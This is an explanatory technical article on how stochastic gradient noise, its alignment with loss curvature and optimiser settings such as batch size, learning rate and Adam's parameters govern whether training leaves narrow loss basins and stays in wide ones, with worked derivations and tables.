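# How gradient noise moves an optimiser out of narrow basins and keeps it in wide ones

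## What is a sharp basin, and why would noise push an optimiser out of it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Most training methods are variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the examples. The sample is never quite representative, so every step contains an error. According to a long-standing hypothesis, these errors affect where training ends because they move the parameters out of narrow basins in the loss and leave them in wide ones.

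### Loss, steps and basins

The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network with parameters θ fits the training examples, averaged over all of them. It can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which θ is the horizontal position, although the landscape of a real network has millions or billions of horizontal dimensions. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

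θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Computing the gradient on all the data takes a lot of compute, so SGD estimates it from a mini-batch of B randomly chosen examples. Gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient on all the data. It adds a random displacement to each update, with a standard deviation σ proportional to η/√B. The variance added per step is therefore proportional to η²/B. Covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total variance over that distance is proportional to η/B. This ratio, called the noise scale, is the usual first approximation to the strength of SGD noise.

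A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. Close to a minimum the loss landscape looks like a bowl, whose shape is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian is the curvature along one direction. At a distance x from the minimum in that direction, the loss has risen by about ½λx². "Sharpness" usually means the largest eigenvalue. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews measurements of trained networks and reports that a few eigenvalues are large and most lie near zero. A typical minimum is therefore steep in a few directions and almost level in the rest.

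The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which descent without noise ends at that minimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this definition experimentally in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They interrupted SGD runs at chosen moments, continued from each with gradient descent on all the data, and used the end point to identify the basin the run had occupied. Picturing basins as separate bowls is a simplification. Huang and Deng describe the landscape of a large network as a collection of wide, connected valleys, in which low-loss paths join minima even when the straight line between them crosses a ridge.

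### Curvature, radius and barrier

The word "sharp" is often used for three different properties of a basin. High curvature means that the loss rises steeply near the minimum. A small radius means that the distance R from the minimum to the edge of the basin, in the direction considered, is short. A low barrier means that the loss has to rise only a little for the iterate (the current parameter values) to cross the lowest pass out of the basin.

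In a one-dimensional well that is a perfect parabola up to its edge, the barrier is ½λR². Curvature alone therefore leaves both the radius and the barrier open. Take two such wells:

| | Curvature λ | Radius R | Barrier ½λR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep well | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Gentle well | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The steep well is a hundred times sharper than the gentle one, measured by curvature, but it is also twice as wide and its barrier is 400 times as high. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and every update adds a random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both wells. In the steep well, the downhill part of each update is ηλx = x, which cancels the iterate's whole displacement from the minimum and leaves only the newest random one. The iterate stays within a few tenths of the minimum, and the edge is ten standard deviations away, so with Gaussian noise it will not escape in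 any realistic number of steps. In the gentle well, each update removes only one per cent of the displacement, so the random moves accumulate. If the parabola had no edge, they would spread the iterate over a typical distance of about 0.7. The edge is at 0.5, so the iterate leaves after a few dozen steps.

If the learning rate is raised to 0.03, each update in the steep well multiplies the displacement by 1 − 3 = −2, so the iterate jumps from side to side and doubles its distance from the minimum every time. Starting from 0.1, it passes the edge in four steps without any further noise. Avoiding this linear instability requires η < 2/λ. High curvature can therefore make a well either hard to leave or impossible to stay in, depending on the learning rate.

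Models of escape differ in which of the three properties they hold fixed. Yang and colleagues built a landscape with two valleys of equal depth, so that any preference between them must come from shape. Because the barriers are equal, a valley twice as wide has a quarter of the curvature. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (Dufort-Labbé, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) treats curvature and radius as separate quantities. Its "pothole" is a small, sharply curved pit inside a broad basin, and its test for escape compares the pit's radius with the distance at which the iterate hovers around the minimum.

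Curvature and radius also depend on how the network is parameterised. For example, a network with one hidden unit might have output b·max(0, a·x), for input x and weights a and b. Doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged. But under a squared-error loss that the network fits exactly, this change quadruples the curvature along b and divides the curvature along a by four. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, a 2017 conference paper, used this kind of symmetry to argue that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain why some networks do better on new data. The objection is weaker against an account of escape, because SGD takes its steps in the same coordinates that determine the radius and curvature, so changing the parameterisation also changes how SGD moves.

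### Noise measured against the size of the basin

The basic argument that noise favours wide basins compares the size of the noise with the radius of the basin. Suppose each update contains a random displacement of about σ = 0.1. Where the downhill pull is weak, the iterate moves roughly as a random walk, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. It therefore needs about (R/σ)² steps to get from the centre of a basin of radius R to the edge, which is four steps for a radius of 0.2 and ten thousand for a radius of 10.

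This comparison assumes that the noise has the same size in both basins, but SGD noise tends to be stronger in directions of high curvature. It also assumes that the pull towards the minimum is weak in both. A strong pull can hold the iterate far inside the basin's edge, as it does in the steep well above at the lower learning rate. The argument supports a claim about narrow basins, and it applies to sharply curved basins only to the extent that they are also narrow.

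When a model has many parameters, an iterate can leave a basin by crossing its edge along a single steep direction, even if the edge is far away in every other direction.

### Where the idea came from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for wide minima in *Flat Minima* (1997), before the argument about noise arose. They defined a flat minimum as a large, connected region of weight vectors over which the error hardly changes, a measure closer to radius than to curvature. They favoured such regions because of an argument from information theory. Weights in a wide region can be specified with fewer digits than weights in a narrow one, so the network has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler, and they expected simpler networks to overfit less.

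An earlier conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, describes how they searched for flat regions. They considered a box around each acceptable weight vector in which the error stays below a tolerated level. They then added to the training error a penalty that falls as the volume of the box grows. They tested this on a toy classification task with 200 noisy training points, where no method can achieve an error rate below 9.27 per cent. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while ten networks trained with the penalty ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The algorithm was designed to find flat regions, and the explanation did not involve gradient noise.

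The link to noise became prominent through a practical problem with large batches. Large batches let many processors share the work of each step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them often did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues compared small and large batches on six networks. They used Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. They trained each network from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving.

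To compare the minima, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. The box let each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). Their sharpness score is the rise from the loss at the solution to that highest loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
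|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (images) | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (images) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

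Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case, so the large-batch runs had fitted the training data. By this score, their solutions were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. When Keskar and colleagues sampled points around the large-batch solutions, they found that the loss rose steeply only in a subspace of around 5 per cent of the dimensions.

They proposed that noise in the small-batch gradient pushes the iterate out of sharp basins until it reaches one flat enough to hold it, and that above some batch size the noise is too weak. As evidence, they ran a warm-start experiment in which they trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the parameters after each epoch, and began a large-batch run from every saved point. Runs that began from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while later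 starts led to flatter minima and better accuracy. By then, the small-batch phase had apparently moved the parameters to a place from which even nearly noiseless descent leads to a flat minimum.

The score in these experiments measures how steeply the loss rises near a solution. It does not measure the distance to the edge of the basin or the height of the pass, so it cannot show that the sharp minima had the small radius that the argument from noise requires.

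Later work weakened the link between batch size and accuracy. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) recounts experiments that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training, and closed the gap by adapting the number of updates. Other experiments reached batches of 8,192 images on ImageNet without losing accuracy by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up. Noise could still favour wide basins even if wide basins did not give better models.

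The geometric finding has held up better, though the differences are smaller in some settings. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a fully connected network settled at about 208 with full-batch training and 191 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the full-batch value was about 202, and the small-batch value was about 71 lower. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that smaller batches led to wider basins and larger batches to deeper ones, which is another reason to treat width and depth separately.

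### Leaving quickly and entering rarely

A finding that training tends to end in flat minima does not by itself show that noise pushed the iterate out of sharp ones. To judge whether it did, it helps to distinguish a basin's residence time, which is the expected number of steps between entering and leaving it, from its occupation share, which is the fraction of all steps over a long run that the iterate spends there. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues relate the two in an idealised model in which the iterate enters one basin after another. If a basin receives a fraction p of all visits and has residence time T, its occupation share is pT divided by the sum of the same product over all basins.

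Suppose there are only two basins, one narrow and one wide. If the narrow basin receives 90 per cent of the visits but holds the iterate for 10 steps per visit, while the wide one holds it for 1,000, the narrow basin's share of the steps is 9/(9 + 100), or about 8 per cent. The share is also 8 per cent if both basins hold the iterate for 1,000 steps and the narrow one receives 8 per cent of the visits. We therefore cannot tell from a snapshot taken late in training whether noise quickly removes the iterate from the narrow basin, as in the first case, or the iterate seldom gets there, as in the second.

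The measurements by Keskar and colleagues don't settle whether small-batch runs rarely enter sharp basins or enter them and quickly leave, and one of the measurements fits rare entry at least as well as quick exit. For one run each of the speech network and the shallow CIFAR-10 network, they plotted sharpness against loss during training. As the loss fell, sharpness climbed quickly with large batches but stayed roughly level and then declined with small ones. If a small-batch run had settled near the bottom of a sharp basin and then escaped, its sharpness should have risen and then fallen, unless the visit was too short to register. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a record of which basin the run occupies at many points during training, such as the one Yang and colleagues obtained by switching off the noise at intervals.

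## What does gradient noise look like near a minimum?

Gradient noise in a neural network is many times stronger in some directions than in others. It tends to be stronger in the steep directions of the loss, and it usually weakens as the loss falls. Noise can carry an iterate out of a basin only if it is strong enough in a direction that leads out, so a single number such as σ is not enough to tell whether the iterate can escape.

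### The covariance of a mini-batch gradient

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, and let g be the average of these gradients over all N examples. The gradient of one randomly chosen example differs from g by g_i − g. The covariance matrix of this error is

C = average over i of (g_i − g)(g_i − g)ᵀ

A mini-batch gradient is the average of B such gradients. If the draws are independent, their covariances add up to B·C, and dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B². The mini-batch noise therefore has covariance Σ = C/B, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives. Drawing the examples without repeats multiplies this covariance by roughly 1 − B/N, which is zero when the batch contains all the data.

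Each update multiplies the gradient by η, so the random part of the step has covariance η²C/B. Per unit of progress t = ηk, where k is the number of steps, this adds up to ηC/B, the noise scale times C. In the limit of small steps, SGD then follows the stochastic differential equation

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) C^(1/2) dW

where dW stands for independent Gaussian increments. The learning rate and batch size enter only through the noise scale η/B, so doubling both changes nothing. Huang and Deng add that momentum multiplies the noise scale by 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum parameter, and that the scaling breaks down for large batches.

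The eigenvalues of the matrix C vary widely. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, computed them for networks of up to about 27,000 weights, small enough to make the calculation practical. Only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the eigenvalues were distinguishable from zero, so nearly all the noise lay in a small subspace.

### Why steep directions are noisy

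The usual explanation starts from networks that output probabilities. Let p(y|x, θ) be the probability that the network gives to label y for input x, and let the loss on an example be −ln p(y|x, θ), the cross-entropy loss. The probabilities of all labels add up to one for every θ, so the second derivatives of their sum are zero. Writing out those derivatives, as *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) does, gives the Fisher identity:

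average of (gradient)(gradient)ᵀ = average of the Hessian

Both averages are over labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. The left-hand side is the Fisher information matrix. At a minimum the mean gradient g is zero, so C is the average of g_i g_iᵀ. If the data's labels also occur with the frequencies the network predicts, C equals the Fisher matrix and therefore the Hessian H, so the mini-batch noise has covariance H/B.

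The condition on the labels does not hold exactly in practice. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, observe that each training example has one fixed label. The predicted and actual frequencies then match only if the network gives every correct label a probability of one, which requires infinitely large weights. A classifier with a single weight shows how large the error can be. For an input x whose correct label has predicted probability p, the squared gradient is (1 − p)²x² and the curvature is p(1 − p)x². The two are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the squared gradient is only 1/99 of the curvature. Doubling the loss function also doubles the Hessian but quadruples the noise covariance, so no fixed constant can relate them.

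Zhang and colleagues replace the Fisher argument with one that does not depend on the type of loss. They pair similar examples of the same class from two mini-batches and translate the difference between the two examples into an equivalent small change in a layer's weights. The two gradients then differ by approximately the Hessian of one example multiplied by that change. The noise covariance therefore depends on the average of the squared per-example Hessians. H averages the same Hessians without squaring them, so examples with high curvature count for more in the noise than in H.

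In fully connected layers of trained networks, the measured noise variance along a Hessian eigenvector grew as a power of the curvature in that direction, λ^γ. The exponent γ was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. The exponent differs between layers, and a whole network need not follow a single power law. Treating the noise as proportional to the Hessian is therefore a convenient approximation. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda use it in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), but call it "somewhat crude". The weaker claim that steep directions are noisier has much better support.

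### Noise that fades with the loss

For squared error, the same alignment comes from a different calculation, which also gives the size of the noise. Let r_i be the residual on example i, meaning the network's output f_i minus the target, and let the loss on that example be ½r_i². Its gradient is r_i∇f_i. Its Hessian is ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ plus a term proportional to r_i, which the Gauss–Newton approximation drops because residuals are small near a good fit. Near a minimum this gives

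C ≈ average of r_i² ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ

H ≈ average of ∇f_i∇f_iᵀ

If the size of the residual is unrelated to ∇f_i, the first average splits into a product. The average of r_i² is 2L, so C ≈ 2L·H. The noise is therefore largest in the directions of highest curvature, and its variance is proportional to the loss. The factor L also makes the units match.

*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) calls this split the "decoupling approximation" and tests it by comparing the eigenvalues of the exact and approximate covariances. The eigenvalues agreed throughout training, except for the exponentially small ones. Direct measurements near a minimum showed that the noise strength was proportional to the loss.

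If the network fits every example exactly, every residual is zero and so is every example's gradient. All mini-batches then give the same gradient, so there is no noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) describes how, on strongly convex problems, SGD with a suitable constant learning rate converges geometrically to such a solution, but reaches a noise floor if the examples' gradients differ at the solution.

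Noise of this kind can stop an iterate from reaching a minimum, but it cannot push out an iterate that is exactly at one. Close to the minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation of the noise grows with the distance. Each mini-batch in effect multiplies the displacement by a random factor, and if the learning rate and curvature are high enough, the displacement grows on average. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) uses this mechanism to explain the preference for flat minima in terms of which minima are stable under SGD.

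Cross-entropy loss stays above zero at any finite weights, so the noise fades without disappearing. Chaudhari and Soatto found that the eigenvalues of C barely changed from 20 per cent of the way through training to the end, and concluded that the noise could be treated as constant. The eigenvalues may have stayed steady partly because their network for the CIFAR images still misclassified about 11 per cent of its training examples.

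### How much the noise raises the loss

Suppose the iterate is exactly at a minimum and one update moves it by a random displacement δ. The loss rises by ½δᵀHδ. Since δ has covariance η²Σ, the expected rise is

½η² Tr(HΣ)

The trace Tr(HΣ) is the sum, over the eigenvectors of H, of the curvature times the noise variance in each direction. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) derives the same quantity from the continuous-time equation and proposes it as an indicator of how efficiently noise drives an iterate out of a minimum.

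Take a bowl with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, and three kinds of noise that all add a total variance of 0.02 per step:

| Noise | Variance in steep direction | Variance in gentle direction | Expected rise in loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to H | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| Isotropic (equal in all directions) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Gentle direction only | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

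Aligned noise raises the loss about a hundred times as much as noise in the gentle direction, but only twice as much as isotropic noise. With two directions, this second ratio can't exceed two, because isotropic noise already puts half its variance in the steep direction. The ratio becomes large when gentle directions outnumber steep ones, as they do in neural networks. With one direction of curvature 100 and 999 directions of curvature 0.01, isotropic noise raises the expected loss by 0.0011 in one step, while noise proportional to H with the same total variance raises it by 0.91, more than 800 times as much.

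This advantage is temporary in an unbounded parabola. With a small learning rate, the expected loss eventually settles near ηTr(Σ)/4, which depends on the total variance of the noise but not on how it is spread across directions. In the thousand-direction bowl with a learning rate of 0.001, the expected loss ends up at about 5 for both kinds of noise. Aligned noise gets close to that within 100 steps, by which time isotropic noise has reached only about 0.015. Isotropic noise needs hundreds of thousands of steps to catch up, because most of it goes into directions where the loss hardly rises. Even then, the iterate has moved mainly along those directions.

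A large Tr(HΣ) does not guarantee an exit. By Markov's inequality, the expected rise in loss sets an upper limit on the probability of a rise of at least a given size, but it sets no lower limit. Tr(HΣ) also does not include the basin's radius or barrier, so it cannot give a residence time by itself.

### SGD against isotropic noise

Zhu and colleagues tested how the direction of noise affects an optimiser by adding artificial noise to gradient descent on the full dataset. Their first test used a two-dimensional landscape with a small, sharp basin and a large, flat one. They started at the bottom of the sharp basin, gave every kind of noise the same expected squared length, and did 100 runs of 500 steps with each kind. Runs with noise along the steepest direction reached the flat basin most often. Runs with noise that had the covariance of SGD also reached it much more often than runs with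 isotropic noise.

The second test used a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters and 1,200 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, 200 of them with random labels. Gradient descent ran for 3,000 steps and fitted all the labels. The experimenters then continued from this point with different kinds of noise at the same learning rate:

| Noise added after gradient descent | Moved to a flatter region? |
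|---|---|
| None | No |
| Isotropic, same size as SGD noise | No |
| Isotropic, with the size tuned for best results | No |
| SGD variances for each parameter, correlations removed | No |
| SGD with batches of 20 | Yes |
| Leading 20 directions of the SGD covariance | Yes |
| Leading 20 directions of the Hessian | Yes |
| Steepest Hessian direction only | Yes |

Gradient descent stayed put at the same learning rate, so linear instability under the full gradient cannot explain the difference. The size of the noise cannot explain it either, because isotropic noise of equal size failed to move the optimiser out. Correlations between parameters evidently matter, because removing them stopped the movement. SGD also did better than isotropic noise in experiments with a network of 9.75 million parameters on two larger image datasets.

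These network experiments measured flatness as the average rise in loss under small random perturbations of the weights. The results show that the iterate moved to a flatter region, but not that it crossed the edge of a basin as it did in the two-dimensional test, because movement along a connected valley could produce the same measurements.

### Differences from a heat bath

Physicists have a well-developed theory of particles that move in a landscape under random kicks from a surrounding fluid, known as a heat bath. In the standard version, the kicks have the same strength in every direction and at every position, set by a single temperature T. In the long run, the probability of finding the particle at θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), the Gibbs distribution. Several of the theory's conclusions depend on this uniform noise, so they may not hold when the theory is applied to SGD with a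 temperature proportional to η/B.

If gradient noise were like a heat bath, with the same strength everywhere, the optimiser would be equally likely to be at any two places with equal loss. SGD's noise varies from place to place, so this doesn't hold. If the noise variance on a level stretch of the loss is four times as high in the left half as in the right, SGD takes larger random steps on the left and so leaves it sooner. Over a long run it spends four times as long in the right half, although there is no downhill pull towards it.

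The points where the optimiser is most likely to be found need not be minima of the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto define an effective potential Φ as the landscape that would produce the observed long-run distribution in a heat bath. They prove, under their assumptions, that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic, meaning the same in every direction. In a parabolic bowl, a heat bath spreads the particle more widely in flatter directions. Liu and colleagues show that noise proportional to the Hessian instead gives fluctuations of equal size in every direction when the steps are small.

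A third conclusion is detailed balance, which means that in the long run a particle travels any route as often forwards as backwards. SGD can instead produce a net circulation, in which the iterate tends to go round in one direction while the overall distribution stays constant. In a parabolic bowl, this requires either some misalignment between the eigenvectors of C and H or noise that varies with position. Otherwise each direction fluctuates independently and nothing circulates, even if the noise is stronger in some directions than others. Zhang and colleagues found that C and H share eigenvectors approximately but not exactly, which suggests that circulation from misalignment is possible but may be weak.

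Chaudhari and Soatto argue that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops. They trained a very small network on downsized images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each epoch. The changes in the weights contained slow oscillations, the weights stayed correlated over long intervals, and the full gradient fell only by a factor of about three. Independent fluctuations around a point would not produce this pattern, though slow drift along a nearly flat valley might.

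They also added a rotating force by hand to a two-well landscape with isotropic noise, and the iterate settled into a cycle around a saddle point between the two minima. No loss function has a gradient that rotates in this way, so the example shows what such a force would do if SGD produced one. Their general result also assumes that the circulating force has zero divergence, a condition they take from thermodynamics. SGD could therefore cycle, which the heat-bath picture rules out, but there is little evidence that large networks train in cycles.

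The equilibrium formula for escape times also loses its justification, and there is a separate dispute over whether gradient noise is Gaussian at all.

### Noise under Adam

Most large language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, with decay rate β₁, and another of their squares, with decay rate β₂. For each parameter, it divides the first average by the square root of the second. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives a stochastic equation for this update, in which the division rescales the noise as well as the gradient.

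The rescaling changes how noise depends on batch size. Suppose the noise in one parameter's gradient is much larger than its mean g, as often happens late in training. The square root of the average squared gradient is then about √(C/B), where C is now the variance for that parameter. If we ignore the averaging of gradients, dividing the gradient by this root leaves random steps of about η, whatever the batch size. The systematic part of the step is ηg√(B/C), which grows with √B. For a given amount of systematic progress, the accumulated noise variance is therefore proportional to η/√B, rather than η/B as in SGD. Averaging the gradients makes each step smoother but spreads each error over many steps, so it does little to reduce the total displacement the errors cause.

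Dividing each parameter's noise by its own typical size makes the variances more equal but leaves the correlations in place. If the noise in two parameters always has the same sign and relative size, it still lies along a single diagonal after the division. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, removing the correlations was enough to keep the iterate where it was. Adam may therefore preserve part of the alignment that matters for escape, although the experiment did not test Adam.

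Mini-batch noise also affects sharpness through Adam's memory of past gradients. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) approximates Adam by a memoryless optimiser plus a correction, then averages the correction over all orders of the data. Without noise, and with β₁ below β₂ as is usual, the correction pushes the weights towards sharper regions, where the sum of the absolute gradient components is larger. This sum approximates how much the loss can rise in a small box around the current weights. Mini-batch noise adds terms that push the other way, in proportion to the ratio of noise variance to squared gradient.

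Which effect is stronger depends on how the batch size compares with Tr(C)/|g|², the batch size at which the noise is about as large as the gradient. This ratio is a simplified form of Tr(HC)/gᵀHg, whose numerator is Zhu and colleagues' trace. *OpenGNS* (2026) catalogues the full ratio for vision, language and diffusion models. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, Cattaneo and Shigida predict that raising β₂ favours flatter regions when the batch size is well below twice Tr(C)/|g|², and sharper ones when it is well above.

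They tested this by training a small transformer language model on the WikiText-2 text collection until it overfitted. A higher β₂ mostly improved the best result on held-out text with small batches and worsened it with large ones. In a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any data, the effect of β₂ on sharpness showed the same reversal between small and large batches. The theory keeps only the leading noise terms and replaces each parameter's noise ratio with a global average, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It describes an average drift, which can change sharpness without the optimiser leaving a basin.

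## Why does an iterate hover around a minimum, and how long does it stay in a basin of given radius?

An iterate hovers around a minimum because the gradient shrinks as the iterate gets closer, while the noise may not. The noise pushes the iterate away from the minimum until the gradient is strong enough to balance it, at a typical distance s called the hovering radius. How long the iterate stays in a basin depends mainly on how the basin's radius R compares with s. A one-line model of SGD in a single direction is enough to derive both s and the time spent in the basin.

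### The recursion and the hovering radius

Let z(t) be the iterate's displacement from the minimum after t steps, in a parabolic well of curvature λ. The gradient there is λz, so each update removes ηλz and adds a random displacement with standard deviation σ:

z(t+1) = a·z(t) + σ·ξ(t), with a = 1 − ηλ

The ξ(t) are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. Let V(t) be the average of z(t)² over many runs that start at the minimum. The new noise is independent of the current displacement, so squaring both sides and averaging gives

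V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + σ²

If |a| is below 1, V settles at the value that this equation leaves unchanged:

s² = σ²/(1 − a²) = σ²/(ηλ(2 − ηλ))

With σ = 0.01 and a = 0.99, s is 0.071, about seven times the size of a single random step. After 100 steps, the iterate's typical distance from the minimum is 93 per cent of s.

Liu and colleagues derived the formula for any number of directions and showed that the noise must have finite variance but need not be Gaussian. Earlier work had mostly treated SGD as continuous motion, which gives s² = σ²/(2ηλ). That is half the correct value when ηλ = 1 and a twentieth of it when ηλ = 1.9. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the exact formula matched the spread of the iterates at every stable learning rate they tried, while the continuous approximation was accurate only at low ones.

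The formula seems to imply that steeper wells hold the iterate more tightly. They do if σ is the same in every well, but gradient noise tends to be stronger in steep directions. Suppose its variance is κλ for some constant κ. Then σ² = η²κλ, the curvature cancels, and

s² = ηκ/(2 − ηλ)

The table compares the two assumptions for a learning rate of 0.01, with κ chosen so that σ = 0.01 at a curvature of 1.

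| Curvature λ | ηλ | s with constant noise | s with noise variance proportional to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 190 | 1.9 | 0.023 | 0.316 |

With proportional noise, a hundredfold increase in curvature raises s by only 41 per cent. The ratio R/s therefore depends mainly on the radius until the curvature nears the limit 2/η. Liu and colleagues tested this case on a linear regression with 1,000 data points and batches of 100. The formula slightly overestimated the spread, which they attribute to the assumption that noise is proportional to curvature. If the noise variance instead grows as λ^1.4, the steepest rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, a hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies s by about 2.5 even far from the limit.

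Noise is not the only possible cause of hovering: sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) produces it without any noise, by deliberately perturbing each update.

### On level ground: R²/σ² steps

The residence time is the average number of steps until |z| first reaches R, starting from the minimum. It depends on the size of a but not on its sign, because reversing the sign of every second displacement turns a into −a and leaves the noise statistically unchanged. The residence time is therefore the same on level ground, where ηλ = 0 and a = 1, as in a well exactly at the stability limit, where ηλ = 2 and a = −1.

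On level ground, the recursion gives the random-walk estimate again: V grows by σ² per step and has to reach about R², so the average number of steps is about

R²/σ²

For σ = 0.01 and R = 1 this is 10,000 steps. The true figure is slightly higher because the last step usually carries the iterate a little past the edge. *On the Euler discretization error of Brownian motion about random times* (2017) identifies the average overshoot of a Gaussian random walk past a distant barrier with a constant, which *On Lerch's transcendent and the Gaussian random walk* (2007) gives as −ζ(1/2)/√(2π) ≈ 0.5826 standard deviations of a step, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The iterate therefore travels about 100.58σ rather than 100σ, which raises the residence time to about 10,117 steps.

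For a stable well, R²/σ² is only a lower bound on the number of steps the iterate takes to escape. If the current displacement is z, the average of z² after the next step is a²z² + σ², which is at most z² + σ² when |a| ≤ 1. The average of z² therefore grows by at most σ² per step, and z² must reach R² for the iterate to escape. The bound ignores the pull towards the minimum, which subtracts (1 − a²)z² at every step. At z = s this loss cancels the gain, so the iterate can stay in a basin much wider than s for far longer than R²/σ² steps.

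*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers trained to rank examples, proves the bound for random steps that average zero. It also shows that a weak systematic push, even an outward one, lowers the bound only by a constant factor. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues likewise treat R²/σ² as a lower bound, up to a constant, in their model of flat wells.

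### In a stable well: exponential in R²/s²

When |a| is below 1, the displacement at any given step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most s. The probability that it lies outside the basin is then at most 2·exp(−R²/2s²). Over N steps, the probability of at least one exit is at most N times as large. An exit therefore becomes likely only after a number of steps of the order of

exp(R²/2s²)

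Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, proves a matching upper bound on this growth rate. As the noise shrinks, the ratio of the logarithm of the residence time to R²/2s² approaches one. The proof identifies the most likely path out of the basin, which in one dimension is the noiseless descent run backwards. With a = 0.99, the displacement along this path grows by about one per cent per step, and the random push needed at each step is 1 − a² times the displacement it produces. At the edge of a basin with R = 1, that push is 0.0199, or about two standard deviations of the noise in one step. A single push of that size is common, but exit is rare because it takes more than 250 pushes in a row in the same direction, growing steadily towards that size.

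Jung proves the same law for processes in which each value depends on several earlier ones. This covers SGD with momentum in a parabolic well, because momentum makes each update depend on the last two positions.

The exponential gives the growth rate but not the number of steps. Novikov and Kordzakhia (2007), in *Martingales and first passage times of AR(1) sequences*, derive an exact identity for the average time to pass a single barrier when 0 < a < 1. Applying their argument to both edges of the well, and ignoring the overshoot, gives a lower bound:

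residence time ≥ (1/ln(1/a)) · ∫₀^∞ (cosh(uR) − 1)·exp(−u²s²/2) du/u

For σ = 0.01, a = 0.99 and R = 1, the exponential alone is e^99.5, or 1.6 × 10^43. The integral raises this to 1.4 × 10^44, and the overshoot triples it to about 4 × 10^44, which is vastly longer than any training run.

In a basin with R = 0.1 and all else equal, the bound is 143 steps, or about 168 including the overshoot. The exponential doesn't help here because e^0.995 is less than 3. The basin's edge is only 1.4 hovering radii from the minimum, so the pull has little time to act before the iterate leaves. On flat ground with the same radius and noise, the iterate would take about 112 steps to leave.

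For small ηλ, the integral also shows how wide a basin must be before the pull makes a large difference:

| R/s | Residence time as a multiple of R²/σ² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | about 130 |
| 5 | about 5,600 |

If a stable basin's radius is no more than about two hovering radii, the iterate stays hardly longer than it would in a flat region of the same size. Once the basin's radius exceeds three hovering radii, even a small increase greatly lengthens the stay.

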